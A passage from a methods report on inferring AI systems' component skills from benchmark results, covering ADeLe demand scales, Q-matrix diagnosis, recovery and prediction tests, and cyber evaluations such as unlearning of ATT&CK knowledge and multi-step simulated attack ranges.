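Guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.29 if the true abilities were spread evenly. By that standard, the layout's estimates were useful for some abilities but poor for ramps.

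The method was very good at finding the weakness of agents that had object permanence but lacked something else. Some of its mistakes came from features that the layout omitted. One agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups, but the layout had no feature for the type of task. From the agent's failures on the other tasks, the method inferred that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which appeared only in those tasks. The method also missed the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with a simpler strategy, such as going to where they had last seen the reward. More tasks that the simple strategy could solve would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion. To detect such an agent, the evaluator has to think of the strategy and include tasks on which the strategy fails.

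Burden and colleagues think the main obstacle is the need for detailed knowledge of the domain and carefully designed tests. They also recommend estimating a few abilities at a time, because a layout with many unknowns needs many test items.

### ADeLe's demand scales

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") replaces the custom-made layout with a fixed set of scales for any text-based task. Zhou and colleagues published it in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint in 2025. Its table resembles a Q-matrix, but each cell contains a demand level from 0 to 5 and above instead of a zero or a one. There are 18 demand scales:

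- Eleven concern general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, judging what one knows, and modelling other minds.
- Five concern knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life.
- The other two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the task has appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person would need).

A separate nineteenth measure, unguessability, records how hard it is to get the item right by chance. A multiple-choice question with four options has an unguessability of 75%.

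The numbers are meant to be absolute. Roughly, an item is at level 3 if it takes a sample of 1,000 people to get a more than 95% chance that at least one answers correctly, and each further level multiplies the sample by ten. In practice, the levels come from written rubrics with three example tasks per level, which GPT-4o applied to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of items and then agreed on a joint rating for each. GPT-4o's agreement with the joint ratings averaged 0.86 on a measure where values above 0.7 generally count as good.

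To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the evaluator groups the relevant items by how much of that knowledge they demand, calculates the pass rate at each level, and fits a falling S-shaped curve to those rates. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve predicts a 50% pass rate. Zhou and colleagues obtained 4.3 for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct from about 3,800 items. The model is therefore more likely than not to pass an item at level 3, but will fail many at level 5.

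A main advantage is that the ability does not depend on the proportion of hard items. The model passed 62% of those 3,800 items. Repeating the level 5 items 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but it would not change the pass rate at each level or the ability.

The fitting procedure assumes that the pass rate falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and it gives this assumption as much weight as all the real data. Abilities above 5 depend heavily on the assumption because the battery has no separate levels beyond 5. The published ability is the area under the fitted curve, which equals the level where the pass rate is 50% only if the curve starts near 100%. A shallow curve that starts at 73% and crosses 50% at level 2 has an area of 2.6, so the method can overstate the abilities of weak models.

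Very few items have a demand on only one scale, so using only those would discard most of the battery. Covering every combination of levels would take hundreds of trillions of items. ADeLe instead uses what Zhou and colleagues call dominant slices. The slice for level 3 natural science contains every item that demands level 3 natural science and no more than level 3 of anything else. An item that demands level 3 science and level 5 logic is excluded, because a system could easily fail it because of the logic.

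The rule still admits items with two equally high demands, which are the hardest to interpret. Suppose all the items in the running example were at level 3 on both of their skills. The slice for R would then consist of the RU items, of which System A passed 18 of 20, and the RM items, of which it passed 4 of 20. A's pass rate would be 22 out of 40, or 55%, which puts its estimated ability to read tables slightly above 3. If the battery had 40 RM items instead of 20, the pass rate would fall to 43% and the estimate to below 3, although A had not changed. A's lack of arithmetic skill lowers its estimated ability to read tables, by an amount that depends on how often the two skills appear together.

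So the ability is stable when the proportion of hard items changes, but not when the combinations of skills change. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the slices depend on correlations between the scales in the battery. They also assume that level 3 means the same on every scale. If one rubric were a level stricter than the others, the method would include and exclude the wrong items.

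### What ADeLe predicts

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to predict passes and failures from an item's 19 annotations. The table compares its AUC with the results of simpler versions, averaged over the models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Annotations used | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
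|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most informative | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did as well as the forest on familiar tasks, but it took 300 hours of computing for each model, while the forest took four seconds. On new tasks, the language model's AUC fell to 0.79, slightly below the forest's. The forest's probabilities were also accurate on familiar tasks, where its predicted pass rates differed from the actual ones by about one percentage point on average.

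New benchmarks are the best test of whether the scales apply to unfamiliar work. On these, simply asking GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 gave an AUC of about 0.70, and the full set of annotations added only about 0.05. The decline was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the battery of 20 benchmarks, which covers few combinations of demands and has few items hard enough for the best models (OpenAI's o1 passed 84% of all the items).

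*ADeLe*, Microsoft's blog post about the study, reports that predictions for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure seems to be the AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUC is not the share of correct predictions. The AUC for GPT-4o on new tasks was 0.85.

Good predictions from the forest do not show that the 18 abilities are right, because the forest doesn't use them. It learns directly from the annotations and the model's past results. The supplement contains a more relevant test, in which Zhou and colleagues calculate σ(ability − demand) for every scale and average the 18 results together with a term for guessing. They tried three kinds of average:

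| Average | Effect of one large shortfall | AUC | Average error in predicted pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Strong | 0.74 | 21 points |
| In between | Moderate | 0.76 | 11 points |
| Arithmetic | Weak | 0.74 | 14 points |

The abilities therefore predict results, though less well than the forest. The small differences in AUC give little reason to prefer one rule for combining skills over another.

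The profiles show patterns that average scores hide. Knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models gain most in logic, quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The last of these results is based on only about 300 items. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the work as resolving the dispute over whether AI can reason, because studies on opposite sides used tests with very different demand levels. Microsoft's post gives the example of a model that can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another.

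Comparing numbers across the profile calls for caution. Zhou and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale, on which an ability of 4 is twice an ability of 2. Some measurement theorists object that any relabelling that preserves the order of an ability scale fits the data equally well. Renaming levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep the models in the same order on each scale, but a model's largest improvement might then be in knowledge instead of logic. The objection is weaker here than for most ability scores because the rubrics give the levels some meaning independent of the test results. But it still applies to statements about how much one ability exceeds another.

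A model with high ability can also fail because of its tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who include several members of the ADeLe team, give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A model that is too cautious takes the $10 and one that is too reckless takes the 1% chance, but neither mistake comes from a lack of skill. The researchers model the probability of success as rising and then falling as a tendency gets stronger, so success is likely only within a certain range. In their experiments, abilities and tendencies together predicted results better than either alone. An evaluator who measures only abilities would record failures caused by tendencies as missing skills.

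## Testing whether the inferred skills are correct

An evaluator can do every calculation correctly and still get a wrong skill profile if the Q-matrix or the rule for combining skills is wrong. Researchers can check in three ways. In a recovery study, they test the method on simulated systems whose skills are known. In a prediction test, they use a real system's profile to predict its results on items left out of the estimation. In a direct test, they compare the inferred skills with the system's results on items that each need only one skill.

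### What each check can show

Researchers can compare an inferred skill profile with the true one only in a recovery study, which simulates systems with known skills, because nobody knows the true profile of a real system. A good result shows that the method works on systems that behave as the simulation assumes, but real systems may behave differently.

A prediction test uses real systems, but it cannot separate indistinguishable profiles. Suppose a system fails most RU, UM and RM items. One evaluator concludes that it has only arithmetic (M), and another that it has none of the three skills. With the usual slip rate of 10% and guess rate of 20%, they expect these pass rates on new items:

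| Profile | RU | UM | RM | Items that need only M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| No skills | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The two evaluators will predict new composite items equally well, even though one of them is wrong about M. Only the items in the last column can show which one is wrong.

The skill names have the same weakness. Swapping the labels R and M throughout the Q-matrix and the profiles would leave every prediction unchanged, but the report on System A would then list arithmetic as a skill it has and table reading as one it lacks.

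Good predictions may not depend on the profile. ADeLe's random forest predicts results without using the ability estimates. Arda and colleagues recover benchmark scores almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.989) from SkillEval profiles, even though those profiles add almost no information to the subtask scores. A bad prediction is more informative, because if a profile implies 18 passes out of 20 and the system passes only four, something in the profile, the Q-matrix or the rule must be wrong.

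A direct test is the best evidence that an inferred skill is real, because it does not rely on the Q-matrix for the composite items. If the test result disagrees with the inference, the cause may be one of the problems described earlier, either a failure to combine skills or isolated items that are unrepresentative.

### Accuracy for one skill and for the whole profile

A method that is right about each skill 95% of the time is right about a system's whole skill profile much less often. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten skills in a profile right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 35 skills it is 17%, and with 100 it is below 1%. If errors are not independent, the chance for ten skills can be anywhere from 50%, if no profile contains more than one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall on the same 5% of systems.

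The right measure of accuracy depends on the decision. Judging whether a system has one particular skill requires the accuracy for that skill, since the average over all skills may hide a poor result. If the question is whether a system has every skill needed for a long operation, the relevant measure is how often all of those skills are inferred correctly together.

Accuracy is also misleading when few systems have the skill. Suppose ten systems out of 100 have it. A method that labels every system as lacking the skill is 90% accurate but misses all ten. A second method finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags nine of the other 90, so it is only 89% accurate, although it is far more useful. Reports should therefore give *sensitivity*, the share of systems with the skill that the method identifies (80% for the second method), and *specificity*, the share of systems without the skill that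 it correctly identifies as lacking it (90%).

A large study of schoolchildren shows how far the figures for single skills and whole profiles can diverge. Effatpanah, Kunina-Habenicht and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large-Scale Mathematical Assessments*, analyzed the answers of 5,336 third-graders in Luxembourg to a mathematics test covering eight skills. They compared G-DINA with an additive model that treats some skills as prerequisites for others:

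| Estimated accuracy | G-DINA | Additive rule with prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate skill | 87% (units of measurement) | 90% (applying mathematics to real situations) |
| Most accurate skill | 96% (simple subtraction) | 99% (simple addition) |
| Whole profile | 61% | 68% |
| Same whole profile on a second test | 50% | 58% |

Effatpanah and colleagues cite customary minimums of 80% for a single skill and 70% for the whole profile. Both models meet the single-skill minimum but fall short of the whole-profile one. Their whole-profile figures are still higher than the roughly 52% and 59% expected if errors were independent, so the errors must tend to fall on the same children.

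Nobody knew which skills these children really had, so the accuracy figures came from the models' own probabilities. If a child has a 90% probability of having a skill according to the model, then classifying the child as having it has a 90% chance of being right, and the estimated accuracy is the average of these chances. This calculation assumes the model is correct. In the earlier example where the labeller forgot to mark arithmetic on the RM items, the evaluator would be more than 99% sure that System A cannot read tables, even though it can.

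For the same reason, the improvement from 61% to 68% doesn't prove that the prerequisites are real. Prerequisites reduce the number of possible profiles from 256 to 60, and it is easier to pick the right profile from a shorter list. Effatpanah and colleagues warn against choosing between models by their estimated accuracy. The additive model fit individual items more closely with the prerequisites than without them, but it did worse on AIC, a standard measure that balances overall fit against the number of parameters.

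### Recovering the skills of simulated agents

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent recovery study on AI evaluation. To match AI systems to the tasks that employees do, the researchers estimated the systems' capabilities with a measurement layout, the method that Burden and colleagues introduced. They used 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks. Two language models rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of 18 capabilities. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the raters hardly agreed, and merged the remaining 16 into eight because many of the demands rose and fell together.

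For each capability that a question needs, the model calculates a margin, which is the agent's level minus the demand. It then combines the margins with a soft minimum:

combined margin = −(1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τ × margin)).

The setting τ determines how much the weakest capability matters. As τ approaches zero, the formula becomes a plain average, so strengths offset weaknesses. As τ grows, the formula approaches the smallest margin. For example, if an agent has margins of +2 and −2 on a question, and would pass half the time if both margins were zero, its chance of passing is 50% under the plain average, 21% at τ = 1, 16% at τ = 2 and 12% under a strict minimum.

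Prunty and colleagues drew random capability levels for 20 artificial agents, simulated their results on the battery with an average accuracy of 60%, and estimated the levels from those results. The table gives the correlation between true and estimated levels across the 20 agents:

| Capability | Share of questions that need it | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrating and controlling information | 100% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
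| Language | 100% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 99% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

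With plain averaging, recovery is worst for the three capabilities that almost every question needs, because the results rarely isolate their effects. Raising τ to 1 improves all three but makes instrumental reasoning harder to recover. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because its lowest correlation, 0.76, was higher than the lowest at any other setting they tried. With only 20 agents, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.90, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

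A more serious weakness in the choice of τ is that an assumption can make profiles easy to recover without being true of real questions. The same model generated and analyzed the results, and Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes only internal recoverability. They leave testing whether real tasks follow the rule to future work. A harder test would simulate agents with one value of τ and analyze them with another. Such mismatches can distort the results, as Burden and colleagues found when agents had features missing from the layout.

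The study also contains a clear case of indistinguishable profiles. The model adds an intercept to the combined margin, a constant that shifts every chance of passing. If all of an agent's capabilities go up by one and its intercept goes down by one, every prediction stays the same. Prunty and colleagues compared a separate intercept for each agent with one intercept for all of them:

| Correlation between true and estimated values | Separate intercepts | Shared intercept |
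|---|---|---|
| Relative strengths and weaknesses | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overall level | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Suitability for workplace tasks | 0.14 | 0.91 |

With a separate intercept for each agent, the method could identify an agent's relative strengths but could barely distinguish a capable agent from a weak one. It picked the better of two agents for a task 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using a shared intercept raised this to 90%, but the simulation gave every agent the same intercept, so the assumption was bound to hold. If real systems differ in something that affects every question, such as how reliably they follow the answer format, a shared intercept would make that difference look like a difference in capability.

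Prunty and colleagues then profiled six real systems from Google and OpenAI. Average accuracy was 57% on questions that need action planning and 59% on questions that need semantic memory, but the estimated skill levels were 2.0 for planning and 5.6 for semantic memory. Since the two sets of questions are nearly the same, the gap between the levels must come from how results vary with the rated demands and from the model's assumptions. The gap may be real, but the recovery study cannot confirm it, and a direct test of planning would be a better check.

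### When there are too few systems

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied a different source of error, the software that estimates the numbers. Exam data usually involve many people and relatively few questions, while AI benchmarks often have the reverse, and the systems' abilities tend to form clusters. Using item properties and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues simulated results under 18,000 conditions and tried four estimation methods:

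- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item properties that best explain the results, averaging over the abilities that each system might have.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of abilities and item properties that could plausibly have produced the results.
- Variational inference approximates the same range of plausible values with a simpler distribution that is faster to compute.
- A pseudo-Siamese neural network estimates abilities and item properties in two parallel branches.

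The classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The estimators that scale well can give unreliable item properties and rankings when few AI models are tested or their abilities do not follow a bell curve. An evaluator with thousands of questions and a dozen systems could run into both problems. The study covers only item response theory, but there is no obvious reason why diagnostic models, which estimate many skills from the same data, would avoid these problems.

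Counting the systems can also overstate how much data there is. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses results from 1,000 open models on 14,042 questions. Question difficulties estimated from a random half of the models correlate at 0.99 with those estimated from the other half. But only 869 of the 1,000 models are distinct, and they fall into just 50 combinations of model family and size. A random split puts closely related models in both halves, so the correlation is little evidence that the difficulties would hold for a new family. Leaving out one whole family at a time would test that.

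### Predicting results on unseen questions

Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested prediction with 41 language models and three sets of 748, 1,351 and 500 mathematics questions. They trained a neural network on 90% of a set, predicted results on the remaining 10%, and repeated this ten times with different splits. They also trained on one set and predicted results on another. In both cases, they gave every unseen question the same default difficulty and discrimination, so predictions could differ between questions only if the Q-matrix listed different abilities for them.

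They measured success by the AUC, which is the share of pass-failure pairs in which the pass had the higher predicted probability, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.50 on average, and ranking every pass above every failure scores 1. Suppose an evaluator predicts that System A will pass RU items with 90% probability and items of the other two kinds with 20%. System A then passes 18 of 20 RU items and four of 20 of each other kind, which makes 26 passes and 34 failures, or 884 pairs. The pass has the higher prediction in 576 pairs and the two predictions are equal in 292, so the AUC is (576 + 146)/884, or 0.82.

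The AUC for individual models was between 0.80 and 0.89 within a set of questions, and between 0.77 and 0.86 across sets. Average results on physics, chemistry and computer science were between 0.77 and 0.79. These are good results for questions that nobody had tried on any of the models.

The comparison with simpler methods is much weaker. Zhang, Gong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.50 for predictions from a model's overall accuracy and for a one-ability model, but both results follow from the set-up. Overall accuracy gives the same prediction for every question, and so does a one-ability model if every question has the default difficulty. Identical predictions always give an AUC of 0.50, however good the ability estimate is.

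A fair comparison would use a one-ability model that accounts for differences in question difficulty. The version of ADeLe's predictor that used only an overall difficulty rating did this, and its AUC on familiar tasks was 0.73. The mathematics study also does not show whether a model's own profile matters. If all 41 models tend to fail questions on the same topics, a method that gave them all the same profile would still score well above 0.50. Predicting each model's results from the average profile of the other 40 would show how much the individual diagnosis adds.

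Zhang, Gong and colleagues also compared their estimates for each ability with accuracy on the questions linked to that ability. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the rank correlation was above 0.7 in at least two of the three question sets. This tests the estimates only indirectly, because most of the linked questions also require other abilities and the estimates draw on the answers to the same questions. Two of the 35 abilities have no questions in any of the sets, so their estimates are meaningless, and the abilities with weak correlations typically had fewer than ten questions.

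The other evidence is agreement between estimates from different sets of questions. For 19 abilities with more than ten questions in every set, the median rank correlation between these estimates was 0.66. The agreement is not automatic, because the estimates come from separate questions. But strong models do well at nearly everything, and the models tested range from half a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, so a single general ability could produce much of the correlation. Repeating the analysis after controlling for overall accuracy would show how much of the correlation remains.

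### Tests designed for a single score

Most AI benchmarks are designed to produce one score. Adding a Q-matrix afterwards is called *retrofitting*, and education researchers have long done it with international school tests such as PISA and TIMSS. According to Effatpanah and colleagues, the main difficulty is that developers of single-score tests keep only items that rank people in the same way. The items they drop may be the ones that would separate one skill from another. The Luxembourg test's developers generated its items from a list of skills, but even they removed items that fitted a one-ability model poorly.

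A Q-matrix written after the test is another source of error. Statistical checks help, but experts still need to judge the results. Effatpanah and colleagues ran a procedure that uses the answers to propose corrections to the Q-matrix. They and other experts rejected most of the corrections because these made no sense for the questions, but accepted a few additions, such as marking one question as requiring work with larger numbers.

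A single Q-matrix may also not suit all test-takers. Effatpanah and colleagues report that Delafontaine and colleagues (2022) studied TIMSS results from five countries and found that Q-matrices refined separately for each country represented pupils' skills better than a common one. Families of language models could differ in the same way if they solve the same question by different methods.

A model can classify people reliably without producing a useful skill profile. The same review describes work by Kunina-Habenicht and colleagues (2017) on a German arithmetic test. Their diagnostic model classified pupils reliably, but its skill scores did not predict mathematics grades significantly better than a single ability score.

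Instead of using a diagnostic model, evaluators can use item response theory to estimate a separate ability for each group of items. *Reliability and Validity Evidence of Diagnostic Methods* (Jang, 2022) compared the approaches in simulations. The approaches classified test-takers about equally well when the items' difficulty matched both the test-takers' ability and the cut-off for having a skill. When it didn't match, the diagnostic model did substantially better on some measures of agreement and substantially worse on others. Its estimates also improved predictions beyond the overall score slightly less than the alternatives' estimates did. Jang concludes that methods based on item response theory are preferable for tests built with that theory.

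Jang also cites simulation research suggesting that each group needs at least 20 multiple-choice items for an adequately reliable score, although some testing programs have used as few as five. By the 20-item standard, many skills in AI evaluations have too few questions. For example, FinCDM has three for each financial concept.

### Comparing inferences with withheld items

The full direct test is to infer a system's skills from its scores on composite tasks alone, then check the results against its scores on single-skill items that were not used in the inference. No published study seems to have done this with frontier AI systems.

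*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) comes closest to testing whether the inferred skills are correct. It estimates a model's proficiency at a skill by averaging the model's accuracy over all questions that involve the skill. To check these estimates, it turns individual claims from step-by-step explanations into single-skill questions, such as which notes appear in a piece of music. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where their average accuracy was low, with a correlation of −0.675.

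This is evidence that the averages partly reflect single skills, but it falls short of the full test in two ways. First, an average over composite questions can be low because of another skill that often occurs with the one being measured, and no diagnostic model is used to separate the two. Second, the check measures consistency, which doesn't establish correctness because a model can give consistent but wrong results.

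The full experiment needs no new statistical methods, and harmless skills would be enough:

1. Choose skills that are easy to test alone. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) provides suitable material, with 53 simple tasks (such as forming a plural or naming a country's capital) and 38 composite tasks that chain simple operations together, so the required skills are known exactly. The tasks are simple enough for models with a billion parameters, so frontier systems would need harder versions.
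2. Write about ten isolated items per skill, in the form in which the composite tasks use it. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, counting six or more passes as having the skill would give the right answer more than 99% of the time.
3. Include systems with uneven abilities, for example by training some of them to lose a skill. If nearly every system has nearly every skill, a method that always answers "yes" will look excellent.
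4. Let one team run all the items and keep the isolated results to itself. A second team receives only the composite results and the Q-matrix, and commits to a probability for every skill, or to "undetermined", before seeing the rest.
5. Compare the answers with the isolated results, using sensitivity and specificity for each skill, accuracy for whole profiles, and the share of skills left undetermined.
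6. Run the same comparison for a one-ability model that predicts the isolated results from each system's overall score on the composite tasks. The diagnostic model has to beat this to justify its extra assumptions.

The number of systems limits how precisely such an experiment can measure accuracy. If the second team is right about a skill for 45 of 50 unrelated systems, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. The interval would be wider if the systems were related.

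Each disagreement would be worth studying. If the second team concludes that a system lacks arithmetic but the system then passes the arithmetic items, repeating the composite tasks with the earlier steps supplied would help show whether the Q-matrix is wrong or the system has trouble combining skills.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes inferred skills should let readers see how far the conclusions depend on the method. For System A, which attempted 20 items of each kind, a report could include the probability of each skill under the Q-matrix as written and under a plausible alternative:

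| Skill | Q-matrix as written | RM items need only R |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a table (R) | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Converting units (U) | over 99.9% | 34% |
| Arithmetic (M) | under 0.1% | 33% |

It is better to report the probability that each skill has been mastered than to report only a 1 or a 0. One pupil in the Luxembourg study had a 30% probability of having mastered multiplication and division, but the profile recorded this as a 0. The report should also mark undetermined skills as undetermined and indicate whether the probabilities account for uncertainty in the slip and guess rates.

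The two versions give different results for reading tables, but here the evaluator can rule out the alternative. It implies that A probably cannot read tables, but such a system would pass 18 or more of 20 RU items only about three times in 100 billion. With real data the choice will often be less clear, and the report should then give both results. The cells worth varying are those on which the labellers disagreed.

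The report should compare the profile's predictions with those of a one-ability model on the same withheld items. The one-ability model needs realistic item difficulties, estimated from other systems or from ratings. Otherwise, the comparison will unfairly favor the profile. If the two predict equally well, the report should state that the results give no evidence of separate skills, even if the profile looks plausible.

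## Reading component skills from multi-step cyber evaluations

A cyberattack usually has several phases, such as reconnaissance (learning about the target), gaining initial access, moving between machines and taking data out. An AI system that fails in one phase cannot complete the attack alone, but it could still do most of the work for a person who can handle that phase. An evaluator therefore needs to know how well the system does in each phase. Researchers have studied this by asking models questions about each phase and by letting agents attempt simulated attacks.

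### Diagnosing what a model knows about attacks

In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied cognitive diagnosis to cyber knowledge. They studied *unlearning*, extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers usually judge its success by the model's accuracy on questions about the unwanted subject. Lang and colleagues suspected that parts of the knowledge can survive when accuracy falls.

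The UNCD-Cyber benchmark takes its list of skills from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior from the research organization MITRE. ATT&CK groups specific techniques under broader tactics, which roughly correspond to the phases of an attack. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from the catalog's entries, and seven doctoral students in computer science checked them. Because each question came from known entries, the Q-matrix existed before any model answered the questions.

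| Set of questions | Number | Techniques or topics per question |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: facts about one technique | 26,000 | 1 |
| Hard: scenarios that combine techniques | 8,000 | 2.1 on average |
| Ordinary computer science, which the model should still know | 2,000 | 1 |

The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to two small models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They saved several versions of each model during training and treated each version as a separate "student". They estimated mastery with three methods: the kind of neural network described earlier, a variant that also links similar students, and GPT-4o, which read a sample of answers and graded each skill as good, fair or bad. The profiles used the tactics as skills (the paper gives their number as 13 in one place and 14 in another) because there were too many techniques to profile separately.

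Some of the results for Llama-3-8B, with mastery averaged over the tactics, were:

| Version | Accuracy on attack questions | Average mastery | Accuracy on ordinary computer science | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Gradient ascent | 14% | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on harmless text | 17% | 21% | 30% | 60% |
| Negative preference optimization, plus training on harmless text | 50% | 48% | 55% | 60% |

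Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference optimization does the same while limiting how much the model changes from the original. In the third row, accuracy fell to 17%, but the profile still showed proficiency in "collection", the phase in which an attacker gathers data. In the fourth row, "reconnaissance" was largely unaffected. Two other versions had accuracies of 56% and 57%, but one had mainly lost "resource development" while the other had weakened across several tactics.

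Lang and colleagues then used the profiles to decide what to remove next. For each base model, they chose one tactic that remained after unlearning, had GPT-4o generate more training text about it, and repeated the unlearning. Mastery of the chosen tactic fell, and general ability declined slightly.

Very low accuracy is hard to interpret here. A model that picks among four options at random should score 25%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a score of 14%. The model in the second row also scored only 16% on ordinary computer science questions, which GPT-4o had also written, but scored about chance on MMLU. Possibly the damaged model keeps choosing the same letter, and GPT-4o seldom put the right answer there. A mastery estimate based on such answers would partly reflect how the answer options were ordered.

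Average mastery from the neural network correlates at 0.93 with plain accuracy across the 18 models in the main results. (The p-value is given as 0.03 in the paper's text and 0.00 in its table, and only the second is possible with 18 models.) Lang and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that the measure is valid, but some agreement was expected because both numbers summarize answers from the same question bank. The high correlation also means that average mastery adds little information beyond accuracy, so the case for the method depends on whether its mastery estimates for individual tactics are right.

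UNCD-Cyber has the questions needed to test this. An evaluator could estimate mastery of each tactic from the hard questions alone, then compare it with accuracy on that tactic's easy questions, which each cover one technique. This would be close to the direct test described in the previous section. Lang and colleagues did compare estimates from the hard questions with estimates from the full set and found similar values, but they compared only average mastery.

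Even a perfect result would only show what the model knows. A model can answer questions about moving through a network without being able to move through one, and multiple-choice questions don't require it to plan, use tools or recover from a mistake.

### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these abilities on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks on which an agent attempts a multi-step operation. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, April 2026). Another, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

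*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how The Last Ones is run and scored. The 32 steps form nine milestones, and a run's score is the share of steps it completes. The agent may use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). When its record of the run gets too long, a summary replaces the older parts. The agent learns whether it has finished the task but gets no feedback on partial progress.

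A follow-up in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones, average steps | The Last Ones, completed runs | Cooling Tower, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | None |
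| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Developers have since released stronger models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for example, came out in June and "improves modestly on cyber benchmarks", according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

The average number of steps completed is more informative than the completion rate, but it does not show where a model has trouble. Opus 4.6 would average 16 steps whether every run stopped at step 16 or half stopped at step 2 and half at step 30. For the earlier version of Mythos Preview, the three completed runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. To find the weak phase, a reader needs to know how many runs reached each step and how many of those passed it.

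A low completion rate may not mean that the system lacks any skill. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a success rate of about 96% per step would produce about three completions in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten attempts, although AISI reports that it could solve all six of the longest tasks in a separate suite of self-contained challenges, one of them only after the testers removed a token limit.

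A model can also stop because it runs out of tokens while it is still making progress. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, three of the five models on The Last Ones were still gaining steps at the 100-million-token limit. The oldest and newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview, had leveled off, probably because Sonnet lacked the ability to get much further and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A smaller token budget would have shown less of the difference between them.

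McFadyen and colleagues separate a model's *reach* from its *reliability* on self-contained challenges that it attempts repeatedly. A challenge is within reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, and reliability is how often the model solves the challenges within its reach. Newer models improved on both across 71 cyber challenges. In this report's terms, a challenge out of reach suggests that the model lacks a skill or had too small a budget, and low reliability resembles a high slip rate. The analysis could not include The Last Ones because it is a single task.

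### Why later skills stay hidden

AISI cautions that the earlier Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower does not necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office IT part of the range and never reached the industrial part. The newer version later completed the range, so it must have the industrial skills, but these results don't show whether the earlier version had them too.

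This is the identification problem from the earlier section in a particularly severe form. Suppose an operation has three phases, and each phase introduces one new skill. An agent can only pass a phase if it has passed all the earlier ones, so the Q-matrix looks like this:

| Result | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes phase one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes phase two | 1 | 1 | 0 |
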